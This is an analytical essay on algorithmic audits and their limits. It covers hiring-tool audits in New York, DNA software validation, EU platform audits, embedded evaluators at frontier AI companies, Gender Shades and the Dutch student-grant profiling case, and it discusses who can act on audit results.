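### A narrow audit with a broad announcement

An audit can mislead even when the auditor is honest. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants through video interviews and games, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue presented the audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the report, disagreed in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). The audit covered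 only a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and not the facial analysis for which critics had attacked HireVue.

This is a fairly clear case of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable. ORCAA's work may have been sound within its scope. The problem was the company's description of it, which most people would read instead of the report. Auditors can protect themselves by insisting on contracts that let them publish the scope and correct the client in public, but they risk losing clients to firms that don't.

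### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much deeper kind of audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that each frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this at once and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison has a weakness, because bank supervisors work for a regulator that the bank can't swap for another.

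Anthropic is now working with several evaluators, including two with quite different finances. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this sort of work over five years. Evaluators would be able to observe models during training and talk directly to staff. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work itself while saying that the money should come from a shared fund or the government, neither of which is available yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what Anthropic wants from evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.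 Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's products being seen as safe.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of Anthropic's models. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR researchers get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

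Two academics whom Krywko interviewed in September objected to the plan. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, worried that auditors who have a desk and a badge at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays would find it harder to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that auditors can gradually adopt the company's view even if nobody bribes them.

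METR's published work so far doesn't look captured. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, after weeks inside the company, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would probably have left that out. But capture could take longer than a few months, and readers can't know how these reviews would have differed if METR had written them from its own offices.

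Redaction has proved to be the more immediate problem. Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expected redactions to be a political and commercial question.

The first big test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and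 October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and arguably serves safety, since Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

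People who can't see the hidden evidence have no basis for disputing METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert's reading would be useful. Anthropic could show the hidden evidence to a regulator, or to another evaluator it had not chosen, and still keep its secrets from competitors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Amodei seems to accept some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators.

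### New York City's hiring audits

Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, more closely than any other law that requires audits of algorithms. Under the law, an employer may not use a covered hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

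The employer must post a summary of the results, including the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the developer, but either of them may pay for the audit. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, though the employer may still be breaking discrimination law. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

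Employers often share one audit. The city's rules allow an auditor to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and each employer may rely on the result if it has contributed its own records. Suppose ten employers each contribute records for the same number of male and female applicants. At nine of them the tool selects 30% of each sex, but at the tenth it selects 30% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. The pooled rate for women is 28.8%, so all ten employers can post a ratio of 0.96. That ratio is calculated correctly, but it will badly mislead a woman who applies to the tenth employer and finds the audit.

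The employer also decides whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives a tool's output. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives the software's score and an interview equal weight needs no audit.

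In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The investigators found no report for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show whether those employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

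Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer who sees a poor result in private can also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool, or by giving its score a little less weight and deciding that the law no longer applies. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors also struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

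A regulator with the power to question employers could determine which ones the law covers. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly waited for complaints instead. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Few could be expected, since applicants seldom know that software has scored them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

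The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They could not confirm them, presumably for the reason that Wright and colleagues describe, but the difference still suggests that the department did not check very carefully. Fines start at no more than $500, so a large employer that expected to be caught might still find it cheaper to pay than to publish an embarrassing ratio.

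### DNA software that met the standard

A law can avoid some of these problems by making auditors follow a detailed standard. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works for software that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA.

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, and the software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by their probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 counts strongly against the suspect. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide by March 2025, according to its developers.

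A laboratory has to test such software before using it. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what these tests should include. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with this and other standards in favour of letting a jury hear the software's results.

Jin and colleagues collected the five test reports they could find in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix, and compared more than 280 pages with the standard. They read each requirement as generously as they could and found that all five reports complied but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

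| Aim of the standard | What the laboratories did |
| --- | --- |
| Test the software together with the analyst's choices | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case |
| Decide beforehand what counts as acceptable | Reports expected results to be "high"; Maryland described false negative rates of up to 16% as expected |
| Test enough samples | Maryland checked how consistent the results were from run to run on a single four-person mixture |
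| Set limits on the software's use | No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample |

The first gap matters most for suspects. When New York City's laboratory let analysts estimate the number of contributors, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several wrong results followed. A test that supplies the correct number measures how the software performs with information its users don't have. New York's report also claimed that trained analysts would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested this.

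Small samples are also a problem. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures, while New York used 40. If each mixture counts as one test, passing all 17 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one in six. Passing all 40 would be compatible with a rate as high as about one in fourteen. The standard requires only "sufficient" studies and doesn't require a laboratory to explain why it considers its own sufficient.

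Much of the blame lies with vague wording like that. ASB 018 tells laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and a laboratory can do either in a sentence or two. The standard mentions finding the software's "limitations" but doesn't require anyone to write them down. It also doesn't clearly say who must do the testing. Colorado's report begins with a memo from the laboratory's quality director saying that ESR, which holds the report's copyright and is apparently the developer, had submitted the summary and data files.

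Laboratories differ in size and casework, which is a fair argument for flexible wording. Jin and colleagues reply that a standard can let each laboratory set its own numbers but require it to state them in advance. For example, Maryland could choose its own acceptable error rate but would have to admit when it exceeded that rate. They also want people outside the laboratories, such as defence lawyers, to help write standards, because those who must follow a rule tend to prefer a loose one.

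The study covers only five voluntary reports, which may not be typical, since STRmix's developers count 91 American laboratories as users. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland claims its report follows it. A stricter reader might have failed some of them. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge and a professional stake. The study also does not show that the software misled any particular jury.

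Written limits do affect court decisions, however. Judges in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. If a laboratory has set no such range, the defence cannot argue that a sample falls outside it.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. Article 40, on researchers' access to data, covers the same companies. The audit covers most of a company's duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society. The company must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions.

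Article 37 leaves the choice of auditor to the platform but tries to limit the damage:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to in the following 12.
- No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee can't depend on the result.

None of these rules prevents a platform from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The ten-year limit breaks up long relationships, but a firm can still hope for up to nine renewals.

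The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit and its own report within three months of receiving the audit, but can leave out confidential passages. New York requires much less, since an employer there can publish a bad ratio without changing anything.

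Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the law before the first audit reports came out. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, they warned that traditional accounting firms would take over the work and turn ambitious ideas about auditing algorithms into standardised checks. The big firms did get much of the work, including EY, which audited Meta's platforms. In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The law allows this if the auditor explains why. Giving no conclusion spares auditors from contradicting the regulator, but it leaves the public without an outside opinion on the most disputed points.

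These audits are also harder than New York's because of what they cover. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio, but she has no formula for judging whether a platform has done enough about threats to elections. She can confirm that the company held meetings, wrote a risk assessment and followed its own procedure, even if it did all three badly.

### New rules in California and Illinois

California's governor signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises as able to assess AI risks. The text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire one.

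It does give companies a reason to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore buy an audit as a partial defence, much as crime laboratories cite ASB 018. That may lead to more audits, but it also rewards companies for choosing the easiest audit that meets a recognised standard.

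On payment, SB 813 is close to the European model. An auditor may take market-rate fees from the company under assessment, but the fees can't depend on the findings, and the auditor must be free of the company's control. However, the agency only has to "consider" these conditions when it writes its criteria, and "consider" is one of the verbs that caused trouble in the DNA standard. The agency can fix this by making the conditions mandatory. It must also set up procedures for suspending or removing auditors, for instance over conflicts of interest, so California could end up with something like the accreditation that Raji and colleagues proposed.

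The law requires less information about the audits themselves. Each recognised auditor must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the report needn't include the auditor's findings about any company. The auditor may redact trade secrets and security matters, but must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so a court or investigator can at least ask for it later.

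The working groups that will help identify standards must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has to consult labour, consumer protection and civil society groups only "as appropriate". If it consults them little, the companies being audited could have more say over the standards than the people the systems affect.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. The coalition advised lawmakers on these bills and supports them. A register makes it easier to identify auditors and exclude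 a firm that cheats, but registration does little to show that a firm is competent. A ban on unregistered auditors also needs a narrow definition of "audit", because a broad one would cover a journalist who tests a chatbot.

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition adds that the law has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. Developers must also publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and update it annually. Because the law defines the companies it covers by what they develop, developers will find it harder to opt out than employers in New York do. But if auditors mostly check whether a developer has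 followed its own framework, the developer can make the audit easier by promising less in that framework.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. OpenAI supports this provision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside these companies.

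## Who can act on audit results

A law can require an audit without requiring anyone to act on it, as New York City's Local Law 144 does. For an audit to change anything, somebody needs four things:

- the result, in enough detail to know what is wrong
- the skill to judge it, or an adviser who has that skill
- the power to change something, which Hoepman calls agency
- a reason to use that power, such as a legal duty, a threat to sales or a personal grievance

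Kun uses two older industries to illustrate how much a company's reason for accepting outside testing matters. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment send it to a laboratory for compatibility tests because nobody wants a hotspot that works with only some devices. Car companies accept roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them. In Kun's view, neither the market nor the law yet reliably puts such pressure on AI companies.

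The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical outside audit of a system already in use. Particular cases can differ a lot.

| | Gets the result | Can judge it | Can change something | Has a reason to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Usually | Yes | Yes, the model itself | Weak, unless customers, the press or the law apply pressure |
| Deployer | Sometimes, often through the developer | Seldom | Partly: how it uses the model, or whether it does | Mixed: it may be liable, but the tool saves money |
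| Regulator | If it asks, or the law requires a report | Partly, with few technical staff | Yes, within its legal powers | Yes, among many other duties |
| Court | Only if a party presents it | Partly, with expert witnesses | Yes, mainly for the parties | Yes, once someone sues |
| Legislator | If it is public | Seldom without advisers | Yes, but slowly | When voters or the press care |
| Journalist | Often, and may produce it | Varies by outlet | No, except through publicity | Yes |
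| Affected person | Rarely | Seldom alone | Very little | Yes, the strongest |

No single group has everything it needs to act on an audit result. Developers come closest, since they can understand the result and repair the model, but they often lack a reason to. The people a system harms have the strongest reason to act but usually little ability to do so. An audit is therefore most likely to have an effect if it gives the developer a reason to act, or if people pass the result along until it reaches someone who can use it.

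### Gender Shades

The best-known audit that led developers to act examined software that labels the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The researchers needed no special access because all three companies let outside programmers submit pictures and receive results.

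Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from pictures of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. They compared results for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. One product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. A comparison by sex alone or skin colour alone would have averaged away part of that gap.

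The researchers disclosed the problem much as security researchers disclose a software flaw. In December 2017 they sent the companies their results, with the company names removed, to give them time to respond. The names became public in February 2018, first in the *New York Times* and then at a conference. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, and the other two companies released theirs after about six months.

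In August 2018 Buolamwini and the computer scientist Deborah Raji repeated the test for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the highest error rate among the four groups minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
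| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

Conditions were unusually good for pressure to work. The three companies had the results, employed engineers who understood them and owned the models. They also had a reason to act, because customers could see each company listed beside its competitors. Fixing the models did not require the companies to sacrifice accuracy. They appear to have trained on more varied photographs, which improved the products overall.

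The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving just as fast. The researchers also did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting facial recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos was already under some of the same pressure. Although IBM was named in the first audit, its gap was still closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. IBM and Microsoft provide better evidence of cause, since both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

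It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond this test. The researchers had not released their photographs, but the paper gave enough detail for a company to assemble the same set and tune its software to it. In its own version of the test, IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99% and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. A US government study later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

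In June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing, IBM left the facial recognition business. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Gender Shades probably contributed to these decisions, since campaigners and members of Congress had already cited it, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the protests.

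### The Dutch student-grant case

In the Netherlands, an audit helped to get money for the people affected, and almost every actor in the first table played a part.

The Dutch state currently pays students about €2,300 a year more in grants if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple set of rules with only three criteria. Students got a higher score if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, and its staff then decided whom to visit at home. The rules did not use ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in vocational education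 and to live near their parents, so the rules gave them high scores more often.

According to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*, two lawyers and a student had reported suspicions of ethnic profiling to DUO, which had previously said that it never received such warnings. The lawyers and the student had a reason to act, but they could point to only a few cases and had no power over the agency.

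Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* describes how journalists pooled cases by approaching 70 lawyers, 32 of whom supplied information about 376 court cases. In 367 of these (98%), the student had a migration background. The sample was far from random, since it covered only students who had gone to court and whose lawyers chose to reply, but the figure was high enough to justify a proper investigation.

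The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the profile, and DUO switched to random checks, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Dijkgraaf commissioned an investigation from the accounting firm PwC, and DUO commissioned one from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*.

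| Date | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 June 2023 | Journalists | Published the lawyers' figures |
| 7 July 2023 | Education minister | Announced the two outside investigations |
| 1 March 2024 | PwC, Algorithm Audit and the minister | Sent the first reports to parliament; the minister apologised |
| 6 May 2024 | Statistics Netherlands | Supplied figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students |
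| 22 May 2024 | Algorithm Audit | Reported bias against students with a non-European background |
| 29 October 2024 | A Dutch court | Ruled that evidence from discriminatory checks was invalid |
| 11 November 2024 | Education minister | Announced €61 million for more than 10,000 students |
| 11 November 2024 | Data protection authority | Found that DUO had broken the GDPR |
| April 2026 | Education minister | Accepted that the state was liable and announced a further €80 million scheme |

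Algorithm Audit needed a second report because DUO, citing the GDPR, did not record students' origins and so could not have compared students by origin from its own files. For the second report, DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which matched them to its own data and returned totals for groups of students.

These figures showed that the profile was only part of the problem. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students whom the profile rated low-risk, those of non-European descent received more visits than others. Staff had added suspicions of their own. For example, investigators treated students who lived with a brother or an aunt as a risk, although the law entitled them to the larger grant (DutchNews.nl, 2024). An audit of the software alone would have missed this, and turning off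 the software would not have ended it if staff had still chosen whom to visit.

Algorithm Audit also found that DUO had detected more misuse among students with a non-European background mainly because it inspected them more. If 5% of students in each of two groups are cheating, and inspectors visit 400 students from one group and 100 from the other, they will catch about 20 cheats in the first group and five in the second. An agency that looked only at how many cheats it caught would think its suspicions had been right.

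Redress has been slow. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that DUO had fined about 10,000 students or reclaimed their grants. The state is repaying that money and offering each of them another €2,000. Inspectors visited a further 12,000 students without financial consequences, and those students can get €500 each. If everyone accepted, the €2,000 and €500 payments would total €26 million, yet the government has set aside about €40 million just to run the scheme. Students can ask for an individual assessment instead, and the process may last until 2030. Some students who did cheat will also be paid, because the state can no longer rely on the evidence against them.

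The minister was in a strong position to act because he was responsible for DUO, which controlled its own rules. He could stop the profile without waiting for an audit. The audits mattered more afterwards, when the court and the government had to decide what the state owed to people it had already punished.

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, have since tested a way to look for bias without data on ethnicity. Their software repeatedly splits students into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for those that the profile rated high-risk unusually often. It then checks on separate data whether chance could explain the difference. In records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, the worst-affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents.

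That result matches the official figures, but the profile gave those students higher scores by design, so a search for high scores was bound to find them. Somebody still had to recognise that many of them had a migration background. The researchers accept this limit and describe the tool as a starting point for human experts. The tool would probably be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read.

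### Audits that settle nothing

The Dutch investigators could answer the main question with numbers. In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) argue that many disputes about algorithms can't be resolved that way. They borrow a distinction from the French thinker Bruno Latour between a "matter of fact", which is a specific question that evidence can settle, and a "matter of concern", where people disagree about what the question is. They apply the distinction to four cases, including Gender Shades and COMPAS, the re-arrest score that ProPublica audited.

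The third case is Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by comparing how they play psychological games with how an employer's best current staff play them. A university team led by Christo Wilson audited the company under contract, with access to its source code and internal data, and found that the software met the four-fifths rule. But the agreed scope left out whether the games reveal anything about a person's fitness for a job. It also left out results for groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. Pymetrics staff co-authored the paper on the audit, and the company then advertised itself as independently audited. Other researchers objected, and the conference that had published the paper introduced rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

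The fourth is ShotSpotter, which places microphones in neighbourhoods and alerts the police to sounds like gunfire. The company has publicly claimed 97% accuracy, though one city's contract guaranteed only 80%. Outsiders can hardly test the system, because they would have to fire a gun or play a recording of gunfire and see whether the police came. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a confidential look at its code but not its data, and the ACLU declined.

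In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, found from public records that 86% of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts over 21 months ended with no report of a crime. In response, a study commissioned by the company argued that a gun might still have been fired. This is a fair point, since the shooter may leave before the police arrive. But the same uncertainty makes it hard for anyone outside the company to confirm its claim of 97% accuracy.

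Geiger and colleagues write that none of the four audits resolved the dispute behind it, although they also rate Gender Shades as having "worked". Both can be true because the companies fixed the errors that the audit had measured, but better accuracy did not address the objection of some critics to the police using facial recognition at all. Geiger and colleagues also assess whether each audit helped the public to hold institutions to account. They conclude that all of them did except the COMPAS audit, which they rate as a partial success. That audit inspired far more research on fairness formulas than efforts to hold anyone accountable. Legal challenges to COMPAS failed because courts regarded its scores as recommendations, and it is still widely used.

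They are right that an audit can be worthwhile even if it doesn't settle a debate. Measurements can't determine whether the police should use facial recognition, and an auditor who pretends otherwise may shut out people with good objections. But their second test is too easy to pass. They count the ShotSpotter case as a success partly because the company's secrecy motivated activists, and by that reasoning almost any audit a company blocks would count as a success.

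A stricter test would be whether the audit gave somebody a result, skill, power or reason to act that they had lacked. Gender Shades gave campaigners evidence and companies a reason to act. The Pymetrics audit gave a conference a reason to change its rules, but there is no sign that it helped job applicants. The ShotSpotter study gave residents a result, but no new power over the police.

### What effective audits have in common

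Birhane and colleagues looked for what distinguished audits that led to consequences. They examined 341 academic papers, as well as work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest effect. For example, investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements.

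Campaigners often got results through the courts. The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The British legal non-profit Foxglove helped to end the algorithm that set A-level exam grades in 2020 and another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Among public bodies, Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US standards agency NIST has no power to enforce its guidelines, and Birhane and colleagues found no NIST audit that had a specific effect.

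They conclude that what auditors do before and after the measurement matters more than the details of the measurement. Effective auditors named a specific target and asked for something specific. They explained their findings to people who could use them, and often worked with people the system had harmed. Foxglove's clients wanted a particular algorithm stopped, and a court or minister could stop it. A paper that reports bias in "hiring algorithms" doesn't identify who should act or what they should do.

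The HireVue case shows that a demand can make a difference. Critics found ORCAA's audit of the company too general to support a demand. HireVue did not announce that it would drop facial analysis until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

The comparison between journalists and academics is unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues compared two of the most prominent news outlets doing this work with hundreds of academic papers of every kind, and investigations often become prominent because they led to change. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Their study is therefore better evidence of how successful audits work than of how often each kind of auditor succeeds.

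Specific demands also have a drawback, because a company may fix only what the auditor measured. Birhane and colleagues add that some harms don't suit audits at all, such as the way surveillance discourages people from speaking freely and the concentration of power in a few companies.

### When the deployer can't change the model

IBM and Microsoft could repair their products because they owned them. A firm that had built an app on either product could not have repaired it, and would have passed the errors on to its own users. Most deployers are in that position, and the law may hold them responsible for a result that only the developer can fully correct.

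Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool advances 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The employer can't retrain the model, but it can lower the cut-off score. If 54% of men and 45% of women then pass, the ratio rises to 0.83. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, though, staff have to read 990 applications instead of 500, and the scores are no fairer. The employer could also stop using the tool, which would help its own applicants but not those of the developer's other customers. If it keeps the tool, the lower cut-off may not keep working, because the developer can change the model without changing its name.

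Making only the developer responsible would create the opposite problem, since the developer doesn't choose the cut-off or decide whether anybody reads the rejected applications. It makes more sense for the developer and the deployer each to answer for what they control. A deployer can also get more control through its contract, by insisting on the right to test the model, advance notice of changes, a deadline for repairs and the right to leave if the developer misses that deadline. A government or a large bank can probably get such terms, but a company with 30 employees will have to take the standard contract, so it needs a regulator that can give orders to the developer directly.

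*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes rules for the use of AI by US government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory. An agency would keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If a model update effectively changed a rule the agency applies, the agency would have to follow a legal procedure, as it does when it amends a rule openly. Courts would defer more readily to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

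The last idea would help judges, who often lack the expertise to check an agency's technical work. Caputo quotes the Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Under the proposal, a judge would at least have an audit to rely on. The proposal would also give agencies a reason to commission audits, though not necessarily demanding ones. The rule on updates has a more practical weakness, since an agency that buys its model from a company can comply only if the company tells it about the update.

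### Public audit bodies

Many governments already employ people to audit them. National audit offices check how public bodies spend money and report to parliament. In the United States, inspectors general investigate government departments from the inside and report to both Congress and the department head.

There is a good case for having government auditors examine government algorithms as well. The agency under audit can't choose them or replace them with someone more lenient. They generally have a legal right to its records, whereas METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could see and publish. They would need to hire more people who understand statistics and software, but a shortage of expertise is easier to fix than a conflict of interest.

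The harder problem is that audit bodies have limited power and mostly make recommendations. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, published in 2021, urged the cabinet, and the interior minister in particular, to deal with the issues it raised without delay. DUO kept using its risk profile for two more years. No one could reasonably have expected a general review to catch every bad rule in the Dutch government. Holstege and colleagues report that the chair of the country's data protection authority has said discriminatory rules are "around every corner".

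An audit office could find more biased risk profiles if it worked with the national statistics office. They could repeat the DUO comparison every year for each large risk profile, without requiring any agency to keep its own records of people's ethnicity. This could reveal bias before there were hundreds of court cases for journalists to examine.

Public auditors can also check whether regulators are doing their job. The New York State Comptroller did this with Local Law 144 and found many possible violations that the city's department had missed.

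Public audit offices have much less reach over private companies than over government bodies. They can examine a city's fraud software, but usually not the hiring software that one company sells to another. Examining that would take a regulator with powers over developers. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League has proposed a federal office for facial recognition, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. An office that could keep a product off the market would not have to rely on a company's fear of bad publicity.

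In the United States, however, Congress can no longer shield the leaders of such an office from dismissal by the president. Caputo recounts that in June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress do this for expert agencies. A president who disliked an audit of a favoured company could now remove the official who ordered it.

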